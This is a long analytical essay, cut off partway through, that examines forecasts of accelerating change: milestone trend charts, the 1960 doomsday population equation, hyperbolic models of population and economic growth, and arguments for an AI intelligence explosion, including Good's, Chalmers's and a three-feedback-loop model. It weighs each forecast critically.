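The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether the trends can predict anything or are just a game of connect-the-dots with chosen milestones. Kurzweil, in *One Half an Argument*, replied that the trends became clearer as he added more points. He asked whether anyone really thought a calculating device from about 1901 offered better value than one from 2001. This is a good answer for computers, because the same measure applies to every machine, but it doesn't work as well for milestones. Adding more lists by people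 who remember recent events best would repeat their bias toward recent events.

Modis (2025) later gave a different reply in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the most important events are unlikely to be forgotten, even over 700,000 years. He adds that his forecasts depend mostly on the milestones since the Renaissance, which is too recent for people to have forgotten anything that important. This deals fairly well with the problem of forgetting, but not with the problem of splitting, because someone still has to decide whether electricity, radio, the car and the aeroplane count as one milestone, as they do in his list, or four.

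Other researchers chose different events and reached different conclusions. Sandberg describes an equation by Gerald Hawkins that fits five "mindsteps", or basic shifts in human thought, and converges on 2053. Robert Aunger found that the time between major transitions had plateaued over the last century. D. J. LePoire studied physics alone and placed the midpoint of its progress in 1925. Sandberg also cites Rescher's law, by which the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only as the logarithm of the investment in them. If that is right, exponentially growing research budgets would produce major discoveries at a steady pace, though lesser findings might still multiply.

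### Modis's peak

Modis thinks that the rate of change has reached its maximum and will soon fall. To measure change, Modis defines a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all the milestones are about equally important, so that

change = constant / time to the next milestone

With the constant set to 1, the Industrial Revolution scores 1/123, or 0.008, because modern physics followed 123 years later. The group containing nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor scores 1/45, or 0.022, because the internet followed 45 years later.

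Modis's complexity score for a milestone depends only on how soon the next one follows, not on what the milestone consisted of. In the 2025 paper, AI arrives ten years earlier than Modis had forecast, which raises the internet's score even though nothing about the internet in 1995 had changed.

Modis fitted two curves to the scores. One was an exponential, and the other was the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic process. They fitted about equally well but led to very different forecasts:

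| Milestone | Bell-shaped curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (first published in 2022), Modis (2024) reports that none of the five milestones in the last column had happened. He takes this as evidence against a singularity.

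Modis's exponential differs slightly from Kurzweil's because the scores grow exponentially with each milestone, not with each year, so each gap is less than half as long as the one before. The gaps add up to a finite date in the early 2020s, which Kurzweil never predicted. But Kurzweil's claim of a doubling every decade doesn't fit the record much better. If milestones of this size had followed that rule, with one arriving between 1950 and 1995, about five more should have arrived by 2020. The missing milestones count against Kurzweil if one accepts Modis's judgment of what qualifies.

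The 2025 paper uses a new set of 14 milestones in human history, from the domestication of fire to AI in 2023. Modis drew them from 128 events, including 25 that ChatGPT supplied and he checked. The new curve peaks around the present and puts the next milestone in 2050–2052.

The record doesn't show a slowdown yet. Each of the thirteen gaps between these milestones is shorter than the one before, and the last three are about 55, 44 and 28 years. The predicted decline comes entirely from the shape of the fitted curve, and it depends heavily on the most recent entries. If a historian added a 2026 advance in AI to the list, the latest gap would be three years and the peak would disappear.

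Modis bases his theoretical case for a peak on a study of cream mixing into coffee. The cup is easy to describe before and after the mixing, but hard to describe in the middle, when the cream forms swirls. Complexity rises and then falls while entropy keeps increasing. But the cup is a closed system, while the Earth receives a constant supply of energy from the Sun. Kurzweil similarly says that evolution is not a closed system. Even if human complexity must eventually decline, we can't infer from the coffee that the decline starts in this century.

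### How much growth is left

Modis also argues from individual technologies. He says that all natural growth that looks exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve, and that the two usually become distinguishable at about 13% of the ceiling. He concludes from this, and from examples such as American oil production, that trends that have begun to affect society seriously have room to grow by a factor of about 7 to 14, which is fewer than four doublings.

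Modis's own examples show how unreliable such ceilings can be. A logistic curve fitted to world population from 1900 to 2009 is already flattening. A curve fitted to population since the time of Christ has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, around the year 2700. Modis also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% within about ten years, though he allowed for later waves of growth. By the mid-2020s, about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

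In a reply printed with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve and that physics sets a final limit on computing. He puts that limit trillions of times above the 2012 level, which would leave at least forty doublings. He and Modis therefore disagree mainly about how high the limit is. Modis argues that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the larger curve is close to leveling off.

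Kurzweil also narrows the law in his reply. In 2001 he applied it to any evolutionary process, but here he defines it as exponential growth in the price-performance and capacity of information technologies. He therefore dismisses Modis's figures on economic output, car accidents and nuclear power as irrelevant. He also rejects the number of internet users, arguing that a proper measure would count bits rather than people.

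The narrower law is much easier to test, and it covers software as well as hardware. Kurzweil cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But the milestone charts have very little bearing on the narrower law, since events such as the origin of agriculture have no price-performance to measure. The law also doesn't show when cheaper computing will produce a given invention, and Kurzweil accepts that hardware is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence. In his reply to the same chapter, Vinge says the critical question is how much computation and software superhuman intelligence would need, and whether progress will get that far.

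*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), published a year after Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still gives Kurzweil's dates of 2029 for AI that can do everything a person can and 2045 for the singularity. It adds that Kurzweil rated his own forecasts 86% accurate in 2010, while some independent estimates were much lower. Such scores depend on who judges whether a loosely worded prediction came true, much as the milestone charts depend on who chooses the milestones.

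## Growth models that reach infinity at a finite date

Several models of population and economic output reach infinity in a particular year, whereas Kurzweil's fitted curve for computing power is finite at every date, however steep it gets. The best-known of these years has now passed. The modelers did not expect infinitely many people or infinite wealth, so it isn't obvious what the dates mean.

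### Doomsday on a Friday

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, and their numbers follow a logistic curve. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960) suggested that people might be different because they communicate. They can form coalitions and share techniques until the whole population acts almost like a single player in a game against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. The paper's model therefore makes the per-person growth rate proportional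 to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is estimated from historical data.

The data were 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where τ is the number of years left until late 2026. The value of k came out at 0.99, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. That is the hyperbolic case, with φ very close to 2. The population doubles in about half the time remaining, whatever that time is. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

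The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so it couldn't single out a day. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026) that 13 November was chosen as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

The table compares the formula's values with the actual population, in billions. The third column shows exponential growth from the actual 1960 population at 1.8% a year, roughly the rate at the time.

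| Year | Doomsday formula | Steady 1.8% a year | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 9.6 | 8.2 |

For about thirty years the real population was slightly ahead of the formula's prediction. Umpleby's list of follow-up papers includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Willms notes that the population was still ahead in 1994, the halfway point. The prediction overtook the real population at about that time.

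This success is less impressive than it looks, because the exponential did just as well up to 1990 and much better afterwards. Over a few decades, a hyperbola looks much like an exponential if it is still far from the date at which it reaches infinity.

The growth rate also fell below the formula's prediction long before the population did. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. By 1994 the formula required 3% a year, and the real rate was about half that. Anyone who checked only the size of the population would have missed the change for roughly twenty years, because the population had started out ahead of the prediction.

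The change happened mainly because people had fewer children. According to Shendruk, the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing smaller families. The equation does leave this out, but the paper ends by proposing it, as part of a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism like a thermostat that would hold the population steady. By the paper's calculation, birth rates would have to fall by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

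*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that there were around 8.3 billion people in October 2026, a month before the date. The formula gives about two trillion for that time and some 62 trillion for the day before doomsday, which would leave each person about two square metres of land. The 1960 paper predicted that its readers' distant descendants would have enough food but would be "squeezed to death". The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly.

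It is uncertain how seriously von Foerster meant the forecast. He had trained as a magician. The historian MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found in von Foerster's papers that an earlier version had humanity "choke" to death. When *Science* sent him a letter about the article, von Foerster wrote a withering reply, then had to rewrite it in a hurry after learning the letter was a joke. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and says it was a tongue-in-cheek argument for curbing population growth before the planet's limits did.

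On MacEachern's similar reading, people are unusually good at organising to overcome famine and disease, which removes the old checks on their numbers, so they have to regulate those numbers deliberately. The forecast was explicitly conditional and its condition wasn't met, so the end of fast growth doesn't refute the paper's warning, though it does show that the equation left out something essential.

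### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's group offered an equation and a rough explanation based on coalitions. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Kremer derived a similar equation from two assumptions: a larger population produces more new technology, and technology determines how many people the land can feed. The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that extra food leads to extra people until everyone is back near subsistence.

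In the version that Sandberg gives, L is the population, A is the level of technology and Y is total output, which for most of history was mainly food. The derivation has four steps:

1. Output is Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1. Land is fixed, so twice as many farmers with the same technology grow less than twice as much food.
2. Output per person, Y/L, stays at the subsistence level. Setting it to a constant and solving for L makes L proportional to A^((1−α)/α). If α is ½, technology that is twice as good supports twice as many people.
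3. Each person has the same small chance of finding an improvement, and improvements build on existing technology, so dA/dt = B·L·A, where B is a constant.
4. From step 2, the population's growth rate is (1−α)/α times that of technology. From step 3, technology's growth rate is BL. Therefore

dL/dt = [B(1−α)/α]·L²

This is hyperbolic growth again, with φ equal to 2. It reaches infinity only if population and technology each increase the other. If the population were fixed, technology would grow exponentially at the rate BL, and the population would stop growing under fixed technology once it reached the number of people that technology could feed.

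The model's crucial assumption about information is that ideas are nonrival, meaning everyone can use the same idea at once. Any number of families can rotate their crops without loss to the farmer who thought of it, whereas a loaf that one family eats can't feed another. This is why L appears in the equation for technology. If an idea helped only its inventor, a population twice as large would have twice as many ideas and twice as many people needing them. Technology would then improve at the same rate in a large population as in a small one, and the population would grow exponentially.

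Kremer's equation assumes that an idea immediately reaches the people who could use it, which nonrivalry alone doesn't guarantee. For most of history, a useful technique could take thousands of years to cross a continent, and many were probably lost on the way.

Another possible weakness is that ideas may get harder to find. Step 3 can allow for this by using dA/dt = B·L·A^θ, where θ is below 1. Suppose θ is −½, so each person's yearly contribution to technology halves whenever technology quadruples. If α is also ⅓, which makes the population proportional to A², then dA/dt is proportional to A^1.5. Technology still becomes infinite at a finite date, because the number of people looking for ideas grows faster than the ideas get harder to find. But if the population stops growing, dA/dt is proportional to A^−0.5, and technology grows only as the two-thirds power of time. Whether technology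 becomes infinite at a finite date can therefore depend on how many children people have, even if θ stays the same.

### What the historical record supports

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, and found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the population for most of that time. He also used a natural experiment from the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut off several parts of the world from one another and inventions could no longer spread between them. If the model is right, regions with larger populations should have developed technology faster and been more densely populated by 1500, when regular contact was just beginning.

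The result was close to the prediction. Around 1500, the connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had nearly five people per square kilometre. The Americas had about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Estimates for Tasmania range from slightly below Australia's density to well above it. Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, was uninhabited because its small population had died out thousands of years earlier.

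But these are only five cases, and the regions differed in other ways. A bigger landmass has more wild plants and animals that people can domesticate, and more of Australia is desert. Either difference could produce much the same ranking even if population had no effect on ideas. The fate of Flinders Island is still suggestive, because a very small group can easily lose a skill when the few people who have it die.

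The evidence for Malthus's half of the loop is better. Before 1500, countries with more productive land or an earlier start in farming generally had more people per square kilometre, but their people were not noticeably richer. This stopped being true during the Industrial Revolution, when output began to grow much faster than population.

Economic output might therefore be a better quantity to follow than population. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a curve to gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, from 10,000 BCE to the present. An exponential fits this history badly because output once took thousands of years to double and now takes decades. In Roodman's best fit, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power of about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. In the notation used here,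 φ is about 1.55.

Unlike the earlier models, Roodman's includes random shocks, so it produces probabilities for a range of possible futures. It gives a 50% chance that growth reaches at least 30% a year by 2043 and a 50% chance that output becomes infinite by 2047.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman's technical version, presents this as an "outside view", a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky for a forecast based on how often similar things happened before. An inside view, based on the details of the case, suggests growth of 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and more countries are catching up with the technological leaders.

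A smooth curve with Roodman's exponent that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of nearly 7% a year in 2020, but the world economy was growing by only about 3% a year before the pandemic. Accepting the 2047 date means giving ten thousand years of acceleration more weight than the last half century, in which growth has not sped up.

The older data are also the least reliable. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, and because most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, estimates of output before then largely reflect population. Von Foerster, Kremer and Roodman therefore rely on much the same population history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent tests would be. Such rough data also make it hard to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a few long periods of steady growth separated by jumps, such as the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

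*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) offers an explanation for both the acceleration and its end. Over the last 10,000 years, extra output increased everything that produces output, including the number of workers, so growth accelerated, as it does in Kremer's model. Then families became smaller as countries got richer, a shift called the demographic transition. Extra output no longer brought extra people, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years.

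This seems the best explanation of why population stopped following von Foerster's curve. It also implies that the old trend alone is not a reason to expect explosive growth this century, since part of the mechanism behind it is missing. Growth could accelerate again if people found a substitute for a growing population, which is why Davidson is interested in AI.

### Two types of growth explosion

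The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In a type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's double exponential is type I, while the equations of von Foerster and Kremer are type II.

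A type I explosion could happen if machines did every task needed to produce goods, including more machines. Output would then be Y = A·K, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines and other capital. If people invest a fixed share s of output, capital grows at the rate s·A. Suppose that rate is 5% a year at first, and technology improves by 2% a year for reasons outside the model. After 35 years, technology has doubled and capital grows by 10% a year. Capital grows by 20% a year after 70 years and by 40% after 105 years.

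Tasks that machines can't do are the main obstacle. If 5% of the work on a product still takes a person the same time as before, even infinitely fast machines doing the other 95% can make production at most twenty times faster. The same applies to an economy if the remaining task is essential and other goods can't easily replace it. Spending shifts towards whatever is still slow and expensive, as it has towards health care and education while manufactured goods got cheaper.

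A type II explosion can occur when capital helps to produce ideas. In one model that Sandberg reviews, the rate of innovation, dA/dt, depends on capital in research raised to the power β and on existing technology, A, raised to the power θ. If capital grows in step with technology, dA/dt is proportional to A^(β+θ), and technology becomes infinite at a finite date if β + θ is greater than 1. This can happen with a fixed population. With β = 0.6 and θ = 0.5, neither capital nor past ideas could cause an explosion alone, but together they give a combined exponent, φ, of 1.1.

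The outcome is very sensitive to these exponents. If θ were 0.3 instead of 0.5, φ would be 0.9 and growth would eventually be slower than any exponential. Economists can't measure the exponents nearly well enough to be confident about a difference of 0.2, especially for an economy unlike any that has existed.

A type II explosion also faces obstacles that better machines may not remove. Useful ideas might run out, and some experiments take a minimum amount of time, such as growing a crop or testing whether a drug is safe over ten years. Ord's theorem rules out reaching infinity in finite time if every round of improvement takes at least some fixed minimum time. A fixed delay is less of a problem for a type I explosion, which doesn't require infinitely many steps in a finite time. But physical limits would stop it too, because a growth rate that rises forever would soon require more matter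 and energy than anyone can reach.

Even if neither type can run to completion, the distinction matters for what happens before the limits take effect. In the example above, the type I explosion takes about a century to raise capital growth from 5% to 40% a year. A hyperbola with φ = 2 that also starts at 5% reaches 40% in seventeen and a half years, and would be infinite after twenty.

### Reading the infinity

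The economists Sandberg quotes accept only the exponential case, φ = 1. They follow the growth theorist Robert Solow in holding that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible.

The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. It would be a remarkable coincidence if φ were exactly 1, and with φ = 1.001 the infinity might be tens of thousands of years away. A failure that far ahead isn't a good reason to reject a model of the next fifty years.

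Exponential growth is also a useful model only over limited periods. A population of 8 billion that had always grown by 1% a year would have consisted of two people about 2,200 years ago, during the Roman Republic. Von Foerster's formula does much better, giving a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago, but it too fails if extended far enough. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

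The population record supports Sandberg's reply to the economists that a model can fit well until something it leaves out prevents the infinity. The growth rate rose with the population for centuries, and then family size, which wasn't in the equation, changed. But the exponential in the table shows the limits of this argument, because a good fit for thirty years doesn't establish that a hyperbola is the right curve.

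Johansen and Sornette treated the infinity as a sign of a coming change of regime, meaning a new pattern of growth. Their population and economic data both gave a critical date of about 2052, give or take ten years. Population growth had peaked in about 1970, and they took this as evidence that the transition had already begun. The gap of some 80 years between the peak and the critical date is only about 4% of the two thousand years the data cover.

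An advantage of this reading is that it gives a deadline for growth to change, which an exponential curve does not. If a quantity is growing hyperbolically, its growth must change before a certain date, because the curve has no values afterwards. Someone who accepted von Foerster's fit in 1960 could have correctly concluded that population growth would have to change by the early 2030s at the latest.

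The deadline is a poor guide to when the change will come or what will follow it. Population growth left the curve half a century early, and nothing in the equation indicated that smaller families would be the cause. The claim that the date marks a deadline for change is also hard to refute. Any real quantity must leave a hyperbolic curve before the curve reaches infinity, so its departure confirms only that nothing becomes infinite. To make a testable prediction, Johansen and Sornette would have needed to specify in advance how close to the date the change should occur, but they took their 4% from a peak that had already happened.

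More detailed models can describe the change itself. The political scientist Rein Taagepera linked population to technology and to resources that can run out. According to Sandberg, growth in this model is hyperbolic at first but never becomes infinite, because one of three things interrupts it:

- If resources run out, the population levels off and probably falls.
- If recycling or stable resource use per person comes first, hyperbolic growth continues until another limit takes over.
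- If the population becomes very large while resources last, growth slows to a double exponential.

Growth can switch from one pattern to another very quickly. The same early curve can therefore lead to decline or to further rapid growth, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which. Roodman likewise thinks the future could bring an implosion instead of an explosion, for example through environmental damage, and expects the forces behind both outcomes to mix.

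Sandberg describes Heylighen's view that since the 1970s people have moved from having many children to having fewer and investing more in each. On this view the feedback continues, but progress now depends more on technology and education than on population size. Heylighen expects it to lead fairly soon to a global superorganism, which he also calls a global brain. The shift to smaller families is well documented, but it doesn't show that people are about to form a superorganism. Constant growth in the leading economies also suggests that education and technology have not fully replaced the lost acceleration.

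### When growth leads to a crisis

Sandberg's type G, the complexity disaster, is a stronger claim than that the regime will change. Under this hypothesis, the connections that speed up growth also make the system unstable, and a crisis forces the change. A bank that trades with a hundred others can lend more cheaply than an isolated one, but its failure can spread to all of them.

Sandberg lists the physicist Geoffrey West alongside Sornette as a proponent. In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), West, Luís Bettencourt and other colleagues applied this kind of model to cities. They found that wages, patents and several other measures of social activity increase faster than a city's population, typically in proportion to population raised to the power of about 1.15. A city twice as large therefore produces about 2.2 times as much, or 11% more per person. If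 a city turns this output into further growth, φ is about 1.15, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

A city that starts by growing at 2% a year would reach infinite size after about 330 years, if its upkeep is small enough to ignore. In practice it would run short of something it needs first and start to decline. A major innovation, such as a new source of energy or a better way of removing waste, can change the conditions and start a new period of growth. But a city that is ten times larger starts the next period with a higher growth rate, and would reach infinite size in only about 240 years. Innovations must therefore come at shorter and shorter intervals to prevent collapse.

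Wages and patents do scale with city size in the data, but the repeated crises come mostly from the equation. Comparing large and small cities in one year doesn't prove that a single city, as it grows, speeds up in the same way. Many large cities have also stopped growing because people moved to the suburbs or had fewer children, and those cities didn't collapse.

World population is another counterexample. For centuries it followed a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, then left that curve without a crisis of complexity, while people in most countries were getting richer and living longer. Such a curve therefore implies that growth will change, but predicting that the change will be a disaster requires separate evidence of instability.

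## Intelligence explosion: machines that improve machines

When families got smaller, economic growth lost part of the mechanism that had sped it up. Machines that can do research might restore that mechanism, because copying a program takes minutes rather than the decades needed to raise a researcher. The intelligence explosion hypothesis adds that these machines would design better machines, which would design still better ones.

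### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version in 1965. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. The result is an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

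Steps 1 and 2 establish that the machine is a better designer than any person, but they don't quite establish step 3, because a better designer doesn't always make a better product. Two engineers of very different talent may design bridges that carry the same load, though the more talented one finishes sooner. Step 4 also requires the improvements to continue without shrinking too fast. In the passage that later writers quote, Good supports this only with the word "unquestionably". Yudkowsky later recast the argument as a question about the growth rate of cognitive reinvestment, or using intelligence to produce more intelligence.

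*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess, and that machines would design all the later ones. Good was wrong to forecast that the first would more probably than not arrive in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*), but this doesn't damage his argument, which starts from the assumption that the machine exists.

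Good also called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*). This condition affects whether the explosion would go well for people, not whether it would happen.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers divided the argument into premises, so that critics have to say which one they reject:

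1. **Equivalence.** Before long there will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. **Extension.** If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. **Amplification.** If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

If all three premises are true, there will be AI++, or superintelligence. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. Each premise assumes that no "defeater" intervenes, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort to stop the research. A worldwide ban on AI research could therefore prevent superintelligence without refuting the argument.

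Chalmers gives two arguments for equivalence. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. In 2010 he thought nobody was close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill note in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the best language models were arguably already at human level by the standards of that debate. They add that superintelligence had not followed, though Chalmers's timetable allows decades for it.

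The extension premise is more plausible if people build AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Brain emulation may not be extendible, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which strengthens the premise. Someone could still reject it by arguing that human intelligence is close to the highest level possible, or that people can't build anything more intelligent than humans.

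Chalmers argues for amplification by mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ system AI₁. If every system AIₙ can create a successor AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least some fixed amount or ratio, then enough generations will reach any level of intelligence. The argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

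### If the gains shrink

Chalmers considers how the thesis might fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might allow only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table shows how different patterns of gains add up from a starting level of 1. This generously assumes that we have a scale on which "10% more intelligent" is meaningful.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Limit |
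|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.59 | 13,781 | none |
| 10%, then nine-tenths of the previous gain | 1.88 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 10%, then half the previous gain | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

A small decline in the gains is enough to turn an explosion into a modest improvement. But for Chalmers, the thesis only has to hold for one type of system over perhaps 100 generations. He also accepts that the argument can fail if someone rescales intelligence, for instance by taking logarithms, so he limits it to scales that match ordinary judgments about what counts as far more intelligent.

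His evidence for the thesis is thin. He suggests that a small gap in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Both objections seem right, and the second shows that greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability.

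Chalmers has another version that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and machines that exceed humans in it. If both conditions hold, programming ability will explode, and any ability closely linked to it will follow. Scientific ability might be linked, but happiness or wisdom might not. This version is easier to test because people can measure how well a system programs without agreeing on what intelligence is.

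### Three feedback loops

In his argument, Good doesn't specify which part of a machine the next machine improves. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three feedback loops in AI development. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained model. In the chip technology loop, AI improves chips by doing the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and make more chips.

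The feedback loops have different delays. Training a leading model takes about three months, though some improvements to a finished model take much less time. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but making enough chips to match the existing stock could take about a year. Building a new chip factory takes years.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own work as training data. Chip research relies more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on in person. Chip production also needs advanced robots. Since earlier loops would probably keep running as later ones started, they expect three main types of explosion. The table gives their rough estimates for each type. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software.

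| Type of explosion | Loops involved | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Months | 50% | 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | Software, chip technology | Many months | 75% | 10¹⁸ times |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology, chip production | Years | 90% | 10²³ times |

The chances leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the overall chances are lower. The last figure assumes the energy comes from Earth. Capturing all the Sun's energy would add about nine factors of ten.

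A software explosion doesn't need the other two loops. An AI-technology explosion can happen without a software explosion if better software can't keep progress accelerating on its own but can when combined with better chips. A full-stack explosion can happen even if the other two have failed to start. It would begin slowly, because factories take time to build, and might later become extremely fast. Davidson and colleagues think people have neglected this case, in which AI far above the human level arrives only after long delays and a large industrial expansion.

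They consider it very unlikely that any of these would take only minutes, hours or days, as Bostrom once suggested, because training a single model takes months. But they find it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. A fruit fly population can double its number of brains in roughly a day, which shows that it is physically possible to copy a small computer that fast. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and machines that make general-purpose chips may need longer to double.

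### Returns above and below the threshold

A loop speeds up or slows down depending on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Suppose AI systems do all of a company's software research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But if ideas get harder to find, the next doubling takes more work.

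Let R be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/R) times as much work as the one before, with twice as many researchers to do it. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/R)/2. With R = 1.2 this factor is about 0.89, and with R = 0.8 it is about 1.19. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take:

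| Doubling | R = 0.8 | R = 1 | R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 14.3 months | 12 months | 10.7 months |
| Fifth | 24 months | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| Tenth | 57 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| First ten together | 295 months | 120 months | 75 months |

The threshold is R = 1, where growth is exponential. Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Ten doublings would take two and a half years at the top of that range and about 18,000 years at the bottom. A company would presumably buy more chips long before then, but with a range this wide, a central estimate slightly above 1 establishes little.

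### Ord's two kinds of explosive growth

With R = 1.2, all the later doublings fit within about 110 months, after which efficiency would be infinite. Ord explains where such results come from. Many recent models start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If A is the efficiency of AI software and C is computing power, the amount of AI labour is L = C·A. Substituting this gives

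dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the growth equation with φ = 1 + λ − β. If λ is 1, a return of 1.2 corresponds to β = 0.83 and φ = 1.17, and efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. The amount of AI labour explodes, but Ord points out that this isn't strictly an intelligence explosion, because the systems could become cheaper to run without becoming smarter. He suggests treating such a model as a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its intelligence.

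These models don't distinguish type I explosions, which outpace every exponential but stay finite, from type II explosions, which become infinite at a finite date and which Ord calls singular growth. In an equation based on powers of A, any growth that outpaces every exponential also becomes infinite at a finite date. Equations such as dA/dt = A·log(A) produce type I explosions without a singularity, but they occupy only a narrow range among continuous equations.

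The range becomes much wider once we account for AI development happening in rounds, with each model a company trains helping to design the next. Suppose each round adds the square of the current level, so that Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ². Starting from 1, the levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If a round takes three months, the level passes three million after fifteen months. This growth is far faster than any exponential, but the level is finite after every round. In the corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A² with time measured in rounds, A becomes infinite by the end of the first round, when the level in the round-by-round model is only 2.

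For growth in rounds, Ord proves that the level becomes infinite at a finite date only if two conditions both hold:

- **The Zeno condition:** the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
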